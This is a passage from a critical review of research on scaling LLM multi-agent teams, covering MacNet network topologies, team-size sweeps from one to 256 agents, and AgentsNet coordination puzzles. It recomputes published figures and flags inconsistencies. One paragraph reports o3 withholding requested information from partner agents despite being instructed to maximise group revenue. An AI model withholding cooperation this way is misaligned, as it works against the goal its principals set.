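Almost all the agents in a large mesh are critics. Each edge requires at least two interactions, one on each side of its critic, so a 64-node mesh needs at least 4,032 interactions and a 64-node chain needs at least 126.

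### How much the last agent reads

A large network could produce more text than its agents can read. MacNet limits how much they receive by passing on only the finished draft, without the two-agent discussion behind it.

Qian and colleagues work out the saving for the last agent in a mesh, which has the most to read. Let i be the average length of a critic's instructions, s the average length of a draft, and m the maximum number of exchanges between two neighbouring agents. Leaving out a few terms that don't grow with the network, the last agent uses this many tokens:

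- if agents pass on whole discussions: (2m − 1)(i + s) · [n(n − 1)/2 + 2(n − 2)]
- if they pass on only drafts: m(i + s) · [(n − 1) + 2(n − 2)]

The first total grows with n² and the second with n. With 64 nodes and three exchanges, the totals are 10,700(i + s) and 561(i + s), so the rule cuts the last agent's tokens by a factor of 19. With 16 nodes, the factor is less than 6.

The linear growth applies only to how much one agent reads. The total number of drafts received across a mesh still grows with n², because the second node receives one draft, the third receives two, and so on. Going from 16 to 64 nodes multiplies this total by 16.8.

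Agents also lose information this way, because they can't see why an earlier agent made a change unless the reason is in the draft. Qian and colleagues report that deep networks sometimes return to an earlier version of the work, which they attribute to agents losing track of distant agents.

### Six networks on four benchmarks

Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and networks of about four nodes for their main comparison. They tested the chain, star, binary tree and mesh, as well as a random network and a layered one arranged like a small neural network. The four benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval, SRDD and CommonGen-Hard. In SRDD, agents must write complete pieces of software, which are scored on completeness, consistency and whether they run. In CommonGen-Hard, they must write coherent sentences that use a given set of concepts, and the score combines grammar, fluency, relevance and logic.

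The MacNet paper compares its system with one agent that reasons step by step and with three existing systems. AutoGPT is a single agent that plans and uses tools, GPTSwarm adjusts the prompts and connections in a graph of agents, and AgentVerse assembles a team of experts. The table gives their scores out of 100. The last column leaves out MMLU and is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average | Average without MMLU |
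|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, step by step | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| AutoGPT | 44.9 | 48.1 | 73.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| GPTSwarm | 23.7 | 49.7 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 61.0 |
| AgentVerse | 29.8 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 67.5 |
| MacNet chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| MacNet star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 68.7 |
| MacNet tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
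| MacNet mesh | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| MacNet layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| MacNet random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

The random network has the best average, but the best network differs from task to task. On HumanEval, all six networks scored below the single agent, which scored 61.0. The chain scored 37.2, the lowest of all ten methods. The chain beats all four existing methods on MMLU and SRDD, but loses to all four on HumanEval and to three of them on CommonGen-Hard. Qian and colleagues nevertheless write that it beats the existing methods on most metrics.

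MMLU has a large influence on the averages, and the single agent's score there looks too low. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 59% of MMLU questions right with a single answer to each, compared with 35.4% here. GPTSwarm scored below the 25% that guessing would give. The choice of questions may explain some of the gap, but a fault in the prompts or the scoring seems more likely. Scoring methods can change results substantially. In tests with *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a shared codebase for comparing agent systems, AgentVerse's accuracy on MATH fell from 79.0% to 25.6% when a simple matching rule replaced the language model that extracted and checked the answers.

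The ranking of topologies depends heavily on MMLU, where the scores are doubtful. If the single agent had scored 59 on MMLU, its average would be 63.5, above every MacNet network except the random one. Without MMLU, the tree and the star rank highest, and the single agent beats the random network, the mesh and the chain.

Unlike the single agent, the networks also combine agents with different profiles and temperatures. In the 2024 preprint, the profiles came from a pool of 4,000 written by GPT-4, and temperature fell from 1 to 0 with depth in the network, so changing the topology also changed the temperatures. According to Qian and colleagues' conference slides, removing the profiles and setting every temperature to 0 lowered performance by 3.67% on average. That would put the six networks' average at 57.7 if the figure is in percentage points, almost the same as the single agent's 57.6,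 or at 59.1 if it is a relative loss.

### Density, shortcuts and direction

Qian and colleagues conclude that denser networks do better, ranking the mesh above the tree and the tree above the chain. But in their table, the chain has a slightly higher average than the binary tree. The tree ranks above the chain only if the star and the binary tree count as one type, which averages 61.4 against the chain's 60.8. The layered network, which normally has more edges than a chain, came last among the six. Denser networks also get more rounds of revision because they have more edges (a four-node mesh has twice as many as a four-node chain), so the comparison can't separate the value of connections from the value of extra work.

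The random network beat the mesh on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.9 points. On HumanEval, the lead was two problems out of 164. Qian and colleagues give two possible reasons. Too many incoming drafts may overload the agents in a mesh, and random edges can act as shortcuts between distant agents, as in "small-world" networks. The second reason could explain an advantage over a chain, but not over a mesh, because a mesh already connects every pair of agents directly.

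Later tests give mixed support to the idea that shortcuts help. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four topologies in debates among eight GPT-4o-mini agents. Random connections, redrawn in every round, gave the highest accuracy and the lowest cost on several tasks. A ring with a few shortcuts came in between, with steadier progress towards agreement. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested path length directly in 480 search games. Average path length had no significant effect on the team's payoff for the default agents, but shorter paths were associated with higher payoffs for a second version of the agents.

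The random network is easier to recommend for its speed, as it took about 52% less time than the mesh.

Qian and colleagues also report that wide networks beat deep ones with the same number of edges. The star averaged 62.7 and the binary tree 60.2, but the star won only on MMLU and HumanEval and lost on the other two benchmarks. They attribute the advantage of wide networks to agents in deep networks being unable to see what distant agents did. But the chain, which is deeper than either, had the highest score on SRDD and easily beat both on MMLU. With about four nodes, a star and a binary tree may differ in the position of a single edge, so these scores are weak evidence about width and depth in large networks.

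Some networks also lost quality when Qian and colleagues reversed the edges, so that the networks gathered drafts instead of spreading them. The preprint reports a loss of 2.27% to 6.24% for certain configurations, which are probably these networks. They explain that merging several drafts is harder than developing one draft in several directions, and they recommend networks that branch more than they merge.

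That can't be the whole explanation for a star, because the same number of drafts must be merged whichever way its edges point. When they point outwards, the hub writes a first draft, the other nodes each revise it, and the added end node merges their versions. When they point inwards, the other nodes write their own drafts and the hub merges them. The difference may be that the drafts in the outward star share a starting point, which makes them easier to combine.

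### The logistic curve

To study size, Qian and colleagues doubled the number of nodes repeatedly, from 1 to 64. They report that quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. They describe this with the logistic formula from the first section. If its logarithm is natural and K = e^α, the same curve is

quality = δ + γ · n^β / (n^β + K^β)

This form is easier to read because K is the number of nodes at which the network has made half of its total gain, γ. If K is 8 and β is 2, the network makes 2% of the gain with one node, 20% with four, 50% with eight, 80% with 16 and 98% with 64. Qian and colleagues suggest about 16 nodes as a reasonable size and say that most topologies level off at about a hundred agents. These two figures roughly agree for a mesh, where 16 nodes have 136 agents, but not for a chain, where 16 nodes have only 31 agents and reaching a hundred agents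 takes about 50 nodes.

Each of the six topologies has its own values for the four parameters, which makes 24 parameters in total. If Qian and colleagues measured every power of two from 1 to 64, they had seven sizes per topology. The topologies share the one-node case, so the 24 parameters would describe 37 measurements. The main text reports no comparison of the logistic curve with other formulas and no test of the curve on networks left out of the fit.

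The two versions of the work also describe the start of the curve differently. In the preprint, which tested up to 50 nodes, quality rose rapidly at first and then levelled off or declined slightly. In the final version, quality rose slowly at first. The formula can fit either start, because a small enough K puts the slow part below one node, but it can't fit a decline. The difference matters because only the slow start distinguishes this curve from a power law.

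Even if the curve is logistic, measurements of small networks may not show where it levels off. For example, one curve might have K = 8 and a total gain of 15 points, and another K = 16 and a total gain of 51 points, both with β = 2 and the same δ. At one, two and four nodes, they differ by no more than 0.1 points. At 64 nodes, the first has gained 14.8 points and the second 48. To tell them apart, a developer would have to measure networks near the midpoint, where much of the growth has already happened. Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem when they extrapolated logistic curves for effective team size from five agents to thirty.

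Qian and colleagues compared this growth with simpler ways of using more computation. When they gave the baselines the same number of model calls, majority voting improved performance by only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. AgentVerse often exceeded its context limit with more than thirty agents. The early plateau for voting is not surprising, but the gain is small for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose MMLU score rose by 11 points with 40 votes in *More Agents Is All You Need*. Matching the number of calls also doesn't match the number of tokens, since MacNet's agents read and rewrite drafts that get longer as the network grows.

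### Rare suggestions and longer drafts

Qian and colleagues tentatively attribute the curve to larger networks having more critics, which makes it more likely that one will raise a point critics rarely think of. They sorted the points that critics raised in layered networks writing software into syntax errors, runtime errors, logic errors, unmet requirements and remarks that weren't about errors, each with subcategories. Networks of one to eight nodes covered about a dozen subcategories. The number jumped to several dozen at 16 nodes, then grew more slowly.

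The mathematics is the same as for coverage, with interactions in place of attempts. Qian and colleagues take the number of interactions to be proportional to n². Suppose that a critic has a 1% chance of raising a certain point, and that each edge gives one opportunity. The chance that the network raises it is then:

| Nodes | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 6% |
| 8 | 7% | 25% |
| 16 | 14% | 70% |
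| 32 | 27% | 99% |
| 64 | 47% | over 99.9% |

The mesh column does start slowly, climb and level off. If the explanation is right, a chain should level off at a far larger number of nodes, because its number of edges grows with n rather than n². A useful test would be to plot the curves for different topologies against the number of edges, where they should nearly coincide. If they do, the suggested 16 nodes suits dense networks but not chains.

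The calculation assumes that critics raise points independently, but they all run on the same model and often read versions of the same draft, so they probably repeat each other more than the formula allows. More suggestions also don't necessarily improve the work. Actors carried out 93.1% of the changes that critics recommended, but this figure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. A network that acts on nearly every suggestion can spoil a correct program, which may partly explain the chain's low score on HumanEval.

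Drafts also became longer, with 7.51 times as many tokens at 16 nodes as at one. Actors revised more often and wrote more in networks with more merging. In layered networks, they changed the draft 92% of the time and the average length was 587 tokens, compared with 68% and 308 tokens in chains. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that length helps on some of their metrics, because a longer text is more likely to meet a long list of requirements. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect length. Asking a single agent for an equally long draft would be a simple check.

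The scaling curve averages all four benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether larger networks get more questions right or mainly write fuller answers. A 20-point gain on CommonGen-Hard alone would raise the average by five points, as much as a five-point gain on every benchmark. Separate curves for each benchmark would distinguish these possibilities.

### Results with newer models

The published curve comes from GPT-3.5, an old model whose output left a lot for the critic agents to correct. A footnote mentions a similar pattern with open models but gives no figures. For MASLab, Huang and colleagues reimplemented MacNet, checked each step against the original code and ran it with two stronger models on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming. The table gives average scores.

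| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Self-consistency | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Debate | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| MacNet | 59.8 | 59.5 |

With Llama, MacNet beat a single answer on six of the ten benchmarks. With Qwen, it did so on only one, and it lost to self-consistency on all ten. Its largest loss to a single answer was three of 30 questions on the AIME mathematics competition, but excluding AIME, it still trailed a single answer by 1.7 points on average. HumanEval was no longer a major problem for MacNet, which scored 1.2 points more than a single answer with Llama and 1.2 points less with Qwen.

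These results count against a general advantage for MacNet over simpler methods, but they don't test the logistic curve, because Huang and colleagues ran MacNet in one fixed configuration. They varied the amount of computation only for self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a curve for a different kind of team, using a newer model. Its system for automated AI research ran 1, 2, 4 or 8 subagents on Gemini 3.0 for up to 72 hours. The fitted formula has three parameters and includes both the number of subagents and the running time. It assumes that performance approaches a perfect score as either grows, so it couldn't have shown a lower ceiling. The fit used all four team sizes, leaving none to test the formula on.

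MacNet's agents don't learn from working together, and its designers choose the topology in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead describes groups of agents trained with collective rewards. These groups settled on a structure unlike any of MacNet's six, in which private messages passed through a hub while most agents paid attention to the others' public posts. As the groups grew, their code output increased more slowly than the number of agents, while their public communication increased faster than the number of agents.

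## Two sweeps of team size: a peak near four agents and a flat line to 256

The MacNet experiments doubled the number of nodes at every step, which leaves out most small team sizes. Two studies from 2026 cover other parts of the range. In the first, teams grow one agent at a time from one to eight, and accuracy peaks near four and then falls. In the second, teams grow from eight agents to 256, and quality stays level. Both results could be right despite the apparent conflict, because the studies share only one team size, eight agents, and use different models, tasks and scores. But the evidence for each result is weaker than the reported figures make it seem.

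### A chain of one to eight agents

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple form of teamwork in which agents running on the same model speak in turn. Each agent reads the question and all earlier messages, then adds its own. After three rounds, the first agent reads the whole conversation and writes the final answer. The agents don't vote, so voting on a mix of easy and hard questions can't explain any rise and fall in performance.

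A team of n agents makes 3n + 1 model calls, and its agents read a total of 3n(3n + 1)/2 earlier messages. That is 21 messages for two agents, 78 for four and 300 for eight. Going from two agents to eight multiplies the calls by 3.6 and the reading by 14. It also changes the mix of agents. The model writes a personality, beliefs and expertise for each agent and is instructed to make the last one aggressive, so the aggressive share falls from half of a two-agent team to an eighth of an eight-agent team.

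Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5, mostly on six MMLU subjects. The small models got worse as the team grew. For the large models, the researchers describe an inverted U, in which performance first rises as agents correct each other, then falls as repetition and conflicting arguments outweigh the benefit.

In Li and colleagues' clearest example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.78% on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. Larger teams have longer conversations, and models can lose track of facts in long inputs, so this experiment controlled for length by padding every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. Accuracy still rose and then fell, and they concluded that coordination overhead causes the decline.

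If the decline is real, the padding rules out length alone as its cause, but it doesn't show what the cause is. Filler is easier to ignore than another agent's argument, and eight agents still produce four times as many real messages as two agents do. Any of those messages may be wrong.

### Six answers out of 51

Each subject had only 17 questions, and every team answered them three times, so the three scores are 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. The score rises by six answers and then falls by four. A team would gain six answers by getting two more questions right in all three runs.

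If the 51 answers were independent, the rise of 11.8 points would have a standard error of 9.3 points, and the fall of 7.8 points a standard error of 9.2. Scores at least this far apart would occur about 44% of the time even if team size had no effect. Reliably detecting the rise would take about 250 independent questions per team size, and detecting the fall would take about 550.

Choosing the highest score after the fact also exaggerates a peak. Suppose teams of two to eight agents all have a true accuracy of 66%, the average of the three scores. The best of the seven team sizes would then score about 75% on average, higher than the reported peak. Five times in seven, the best score would belong to a team of three to seven agents, so noise alone would usually look like a rise and a fall.

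Repeated answers to one question aren't independent. If a model answers a question the same way each time, its scores vary less from run to run than this calculation assumes, so the peak could be real for these 17 questions. But the 51 answers would then contain little more information than 17, and another 17 questions might not show a peak.

Li and colleagues also limit their rule to teams that are "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two team sizes match or outperform a single agent. This definition excludes teams that get steadily worse from the start, so they don't count against the rule.

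### Llama's losses from the first added agent

The losses with Llama-3.1-70B are much larger than Qwen's gain. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 58.82% with one agent to 25.49% with eight, a loss of 17 answers out of 51 and about 3.6 standard errors. On abstract algebra, it fell from 52.94% to 25.49%. Both final scores are about what guessing among four options would give. In most subjects, scores fell below the single agent's with the first added agents and stayed there, so adding agents produced no peak.

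Philosophy scores followed a U shape rather than an inverted U. Llama scored 94.12% alone, 60.78% with four agents and 74.51% with eight. Li and colleagues say scores partly recovered because many agents in the largest team repeated the right answer, which outweighed the mistakes of a few.

One of their transcripts shows how a team can miss an answer that should be easy to check. Three agents had to find all the zeros of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x in arithmetic modulo 5, which means trying the numbers 0 to 4. The correct answer is 0 and 4. The agents checked 0 and 1 correctly. For 2, one agent used a different polynomial by mistake, and neither of the others noticed. Nobody tried 3 or 4. The first agent then announced that 0 was the only zero, now naming the wrong polynomial, and the others thanked each other. This failure happened with only three agents, fewer than the supposed best size, and it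 depended on agents accepting each other's work unchecked.

The best team size also varies. On college physics, Llama's score peaked at four agents (60.78%) in one appendix and at seven (50.98%) in another. Qwen's score peaked at two agents in the ordinary chain, but with padding it was flat from three agents to six.

To test whether the chain caused the decline, Li and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B in AutoGen, a framework in which the agents share a group chat and the order of speakers can vary. On abstract algebra, the team scored 75.00% with four or five agents and 50.00% with six. On philosophy, accuracy fell steadily from 94.12% with two agents to 86.67% with eight. They count both results as support for the inverted U, though accuracy on philosophy never rose.

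Scores of 75.00%, 50.00% and 86.67% are impossible with 51 answers. They would fit 12 of 16, 8 of 16 and 13 of 15 correct, which suggests that some answers are missing and that the samples may be even smaller than in the chain. The sudden drop at six agents could reflect a difference of four questions.

Even a real peak wouldn't make the chain a good choice, because on abstract algebra a single Llama agent that wrote out its reasoning step by step beat chains of every size.

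### A peak at five agents under a time limit

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) also found a peak at a small size, and they explained the decline more concretely. They tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each larger team adds specialist roles as well as agents. The team of three has a solver, a tester and a summariser. The team of five adds an explorer and an approver, and the team of seven separates planning from solving. Larger teams also have more points at which an agent can send work back.

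| Agents | GPT-5-mini, tasks solved | GPT-5-mini, unit tests passed | GPT-5-nano, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 51.4% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 53.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 54.3% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 10.5% |

With five agents instead of one, GPT-5-mini solved between four and five more tasks per run, while the weaker GPT-5-nano barely improved. A task counts as solved only if the solution passes every unit test. Counting the tests separately gives a shallower curve, with a gain of 2.9 points, and some teams' results varied by more than that between runs.

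Much of the drop at seven agents comes from the benchmark's time limit. With GPT-5-mini, an average of 3.3 tasks per run timed out with one agent, compared with 50 with seven agents, which is more than half the tasks. A longer limit might move the peak to seven agents or remove it, so a forecast from smaller teams would have to include the time that each added agent takes.

The five-agent team outperformed the single agent but wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens. Three attempts by the single agent used about three times the tokens of one attempt and solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once. With a reliable checker to pick out the successes, repeating the single agent would have beaten the five-agent team's 34.8%.

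### Level quality from 8 agents to 256

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of organising much larger teams. The best-performing protocol, Sequential, resembles a single pass through Li and colleagues' chain, but lets agents contribute nothing. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each one sees the finished work of those before it and chooses its own role. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on tasks that had several dependent phases, Sequential scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 when one agent assigned the roles.

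The level curve comes from two separate experiments with GPT-4.1-mini. In the first, agents had fixed roles, and in the second they organised themselves.

| Agents | Fixed roles, quality | Fixed roles, tokens per task | Self-organised, quality | Self-organised, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.954 | 3,164 | | |
| 16 | 0.952 | 3,200 | | |
| 32 | 0.955 | 3,270 | | |
| 64 | 0.949 | 3,537 | 0.964 | 10.9 |
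| 96 | | | 0.962 | 10.9 |
| 128 | | | 0.958 | 11.5 |
| 256 | | | 0.967 | 13.0 |

The self-organised teams probably didn't use the Sequential protocol. If agents had worked strictly one after another, quadrupling their number should have made the runs take far longer, but running time rose by only 19%.

Another model scored the work from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16 and ranges from 0.25 to 1. GPT-4o judged the first experiment and GPT-5.4 the second, so the difference between 0.949 and 0.964 at 64 agents could come from the change of judge as easily as from how the agents organised themselves.

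On this scale, the eight-agent team already averaged 15.3 marks out of 16, so no larger team could have beaten it by more than three quarters of a mark. The curve would therefore look nearly flat even if the extra agents helped. Scores differ by at most a tenth of a mark in the first experiment and about a seventh in the second.

The second experiment used tasks from the easiest of Dochkina's four levels, which have three to five steps in a single field. On the hardest level, where stakeholders disagree and information is missing, the same model scored 0.614, or just under ten marks, with 32 or 64 agents. A sweep on those tasks would have left plenty of room for a gain. Testing one agent working alone would also help, since Dochkina's smallest teams had four.

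Quality had room to fall but didn't. Dochkina reports no significant difference between 64 and 256 agents (p = 0.61), though the test was probably less sensitive than you would expect from 6,000 runs. If the runs were split evenly and the published spread describes single runs, the gap between 128 and 256 agents is about seven standard errors, which a test on all the runs should have detected. But that gap is tiny and favours the larger team, so it is still reasonable to conclude that extra agents did no harm on easy tasks.

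### How many agents did any work

In the experiment with fixed roles, going from 8 agents to 64 added 373 tokens per task. That is fewer than seven tokens for each new agent, too few to tell it what the task was. By comparison, the 16 Claude agents in the Sequential test used about 37,000 tokens per task, or 2,300 each. The whole 64-agent team used about as many tokens as one and a half of those agents. Unless the count leaves out most of the text, nearly all the added agents did nothing, so it is unsurprising that quality stayed level.

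The self-organised teams were more active. About 45% of the 256 agents chose not to contribute, which left about 141 at work. Dochkina describes this opting out as a way for the team to save money, but also reports that costs rose 4.6-fold when the team grew fourfold, from 64 to 256 agents. Idle agents evidently still cost money, perhaps because an agent has to read the task before it can decide to opt out.

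The agents that did take part may not have added much variety either. Teams of eight generated 5,006 different role names over the experiment, and teams of 64 generated 5,010.

The freedom to abstain could explain why these teams avoided the losses that Li and colleagues saw in their chain, where every agent has to speak three times even if the first message was already correct. A team whose surplus agents stay silent is in effect a smaller team, so we can infer little from results at a nominal count of 256 about how 256 active agents would perform.

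### Twenty agents with their own tasks

Agents can't easily stay idle when each has work of its own. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave every agent two tasks at a time. Each task needed four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, and they lost nothing by sharing. All were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

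Requests take about one round to fill, so a team can complete roughly one task per agent per round. Over 20 rounds, that is 200 tasks for ten agents and 400 for twenty. A scripted policy that always asks, shares and submits immediately completed 204 tasks with ten agents and 400 with twenty.

Yadav and colleagues report that doubling the team to twenty agents cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency" from 99.8% to 73.2%. They define this as the share of tasks that are submitted, counting only tasks for which an agent already has all the pieces. But every figure they give for twenty agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure. The comparison below uses the same measure for both team sizes.

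| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of 200 | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |
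| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lost about seven points, not 27. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks in total with twenty agents, but six completed fewer per agent. The loss per agent clearly exceeds the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and just exceeds it for DeepSeek-R1. The scripted policy kept pace with the ceiling, so the losses must come from the models' behaviour.

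A prediction that twice as many agents would do twice as much work would be 10% too high for Gemini and 30% too high for Claude. With only two team sizes, we can't tell whether the loss per agent levels off or grows.

The cause is also uncertain. Yadav and colleagues suggest that agents struggle with more partners and more possible actions. They also report that agents in the larger teams respond to requests less often, but all nine response rates are 0.85 times the rate for ten agents, even for the scripted policy. Separate measurements wouldn't produce the same ratio nine times, so these rates can't support the explanation.

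At ten agents, o3 struggled mainly because it withheld information. When a program answered all requests automatically, o3's output rose from 17% to 95% of the scripted policy's. Agents can withhold information in small teams too, which may be why o3 did no worse per agent with twenty agents than with ten.

### A few agents drive most of the discussion

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for patterns in how agents participate rather than in how well they perform. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, and increased the workload with team size. They call each intermediate statement a claim. A claim and all the delegations, revisions, objections and mergers that follow from it form a cascade, and the cascade's size is the number of these events.

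Most cascades are small and a few are enormous. Venkatesh and Cui fit their sizes with a truncated power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) · e^(−x/x_c)

Here α sets how quickly large cascades become rare, and x_c is the size beyond which context and token limits cut them off. The fitted α is 2.22, so about 6% of the cascades in the fitted range are more than ten times as large as the smallest ones there, as long as that size is well below x_c.

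They explain the pattern by agents' tendency to take up claims that have already received attention. The chance that agents take up a claim is proportional to the activity it has already received, raised to a power β. If β is 1, a claim with ten responses is ten times as likely to get the next one as a claim with one response. Agents whose claims are taken up early stay at the centre of the team's activity. In large teams, the most active tenth of the participating agents did up to 34% of the work, compared with the 10% they would do if it were shared equally.

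The largest cascade also grows with team size N, roughly as N^0.85. From 8 agents to 512, that is a 34-fold increase, while the largest merger of several claims grows about sixfold. Some of this growth occurs because larger teams produce more cascades, and the maximum of a larger sample tends to be higher.

Venkatesh and Cui say that the exponent α stays between 2 and 3 across tasks and topologies, but their published values run from 1.82 to 3.07. In all 16 combinations of task and event type, the exponent is exactly 0.30 lower for a mesh than for a chain, and exactly 0.16 lower for a star than for a chain. Separate fits to a few thousand events each should vary by a few hundredths by chance alone. The 64 values therefore can't all be independent estimates, and the claim that one law holds everywhere needs checking against the raw data.

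Even a dependable law of participation wouldn't predict performance by itself. To connect the two, Venkatesh and Cui propose that as teams grow, their ability to open lines of argument improves faster than their ability to bring them together. Mergers fell from 0.21 per expanding event in small cascades and small teams to 0.07 in the largest cascades at 512 agents. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most active runs failed. Task difficulty may partly explain this pattern, since hard tasks provoke more discussion and also fail more often.

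An intervention gives better evidence that poor merging is a cause of failure. When a cascade had expanded too far without merging, the system made agents merge its branches before continuing. The success rate rose by a relative 2.1% for question answering in a chain and a relative 12.3% for planning in a mesh, where the imbalance had been greatest.

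## Coordination puzzles on networks of 4 to 100 agents

AgentsNet, a benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues, sets puzzles about the network itself, unlike a debate, in which every agent sees the whole question and could answer it alone. Each agent knows only its own name, its neighbours' names and the total number of agents, and must learn anything else through messages. The topology therefore limits what a team can do, and we can calculate some of those limits before running any model.

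### Five puzzles on a chain of four

The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then each gives a final answer. Suppose four agents form a chain: Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan. The five puzzles and their solutions would be:

- **Colouring.** Each agent joins a group, and neighbours must be in different groups. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so here it is three. Groups 1, 2, 1, 2 are a solution.
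- **Matching.** Agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired agents are neighbours. Ann with Ben and Cat with Dan is a solution. So is Ben with Cat alone, because Ann and Dan aren't neighbours.
- **Vertex cover.** The agents choose coordinators so that every channel has a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator is superfluous. Ben and Cat are a solution. Adding Ann would break the second condition, because Ben already covers her only channel.
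- **Leader election.** Exactly one agent says it is the leader.
- **Consensus.** All agents give the same value, 0 or 1.

These puzzles are easy for anyone who can see the whole chain, but harder for the agents. Suppose all four start the colouring puzzle in Group 1. Each notices a clash, reasons as the others do, and moves to Group 2, where they clash again. They need a rule for the order in which they choose. For example, each agent could wait until its neighbours with alphabetically earlier names have chosen, then take the lowest-numbered group those neighbours haven't taken. Ann would take Group 1 at once, Ben Group 2 after one round, Cat Group 1 after two, and Dan Group 2 after three. But the agents start without a rule, so they have to agree on one through the same channels, and in the same limited rounds, that they use to solve the puzzle.

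Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had this problem. One left the crowded Group 2 for Group 3, then found that five other agents were also proposing Group 3.

### The fewest rounds that distance allows

A message moves only one step per round, so if a task depends on information from the whole network, no model can reliably solve it in fewer rounds than that information takes to travel.

Leader election is such a task. A simple program can solve it by having every agent pass on the alphabetically earliest name it has heard so far. After as many rounds as the diameter D, every agent knows the earliest name in the network, and only the agent with that name says yes. With fewer rounds, two distant agents might each think their own name is the earliest. Agents can still succeed in fewer rounds by luck. If 100 agents ignore all messages and each says yes with probability 1/100, exactly one says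 yes 37% of the time.

Grötschla and colleagues list consensus as subject to the same limit, but the limit doesn't apply to their version of the puzzle. In the classical problem, each agent starts with a value and the group has to settle on one of those values, so information must travel between agents. Agents in AgentsNet have no starting values, so a team whose agents always answer 0 succeeds without sending a message.

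The other three puzzles are local, because an agent's answer only has to fit its neighbours' answers. The theoretical minimum number of rounds grows with log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. In base 2, log* n is 4 for both 100 and 65,536 agents. Known methods can take longer than this minimum, but local puzzles don't require a message to cross the network.

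A shorter distance usually means that some agents have more to read, as the table shows for 100 agents. The last column assumes that in every round agents reread all the messages they have received so far, as in AgentsNet, where each prompt includes the chat history. An agent with d neighbours then reads d·T(T + 1)/2 messages over T rounds.

| Shape | Rounds to cross | Rounds at 2D + 1 | Messages to the busiest agent, per round | Messages in the network, per round | Messages the busiest agent reads in total |
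|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 199 | 2 | 198 | 39,800 |
| Star | 2 | 5 | 99 | 198 | 1,485 |
| Mesh | 1 | 3 | 99 | 9,900 | 594 |

In a mesh, every agent has the same load as the hub of a star. The chain has the lightest load per round, but it requires by far the most reading over all rounds because its agents reread their history so many times.

### Ten models on networks of up to 16 agents

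Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 27 small-world, scale-free and Delaunay networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Small-world networks have tight clusters with a few shortcuts, and scale-free networks have a few well-connected hubs. Delaunay networks connect nearby points on a plane, so they have no long-distance links.

Leader election and consensus ran for 2D + 1 rounds. The local puzzles ran for four, five or six rounds, depending on network size. A puzzle counted as solved only if all the agents' answers together satisfied its conditions. The table gives the percentage solved.

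| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 75 | 73 | 89 | 99 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 55 | 40 | 96 | 100 | 70 |
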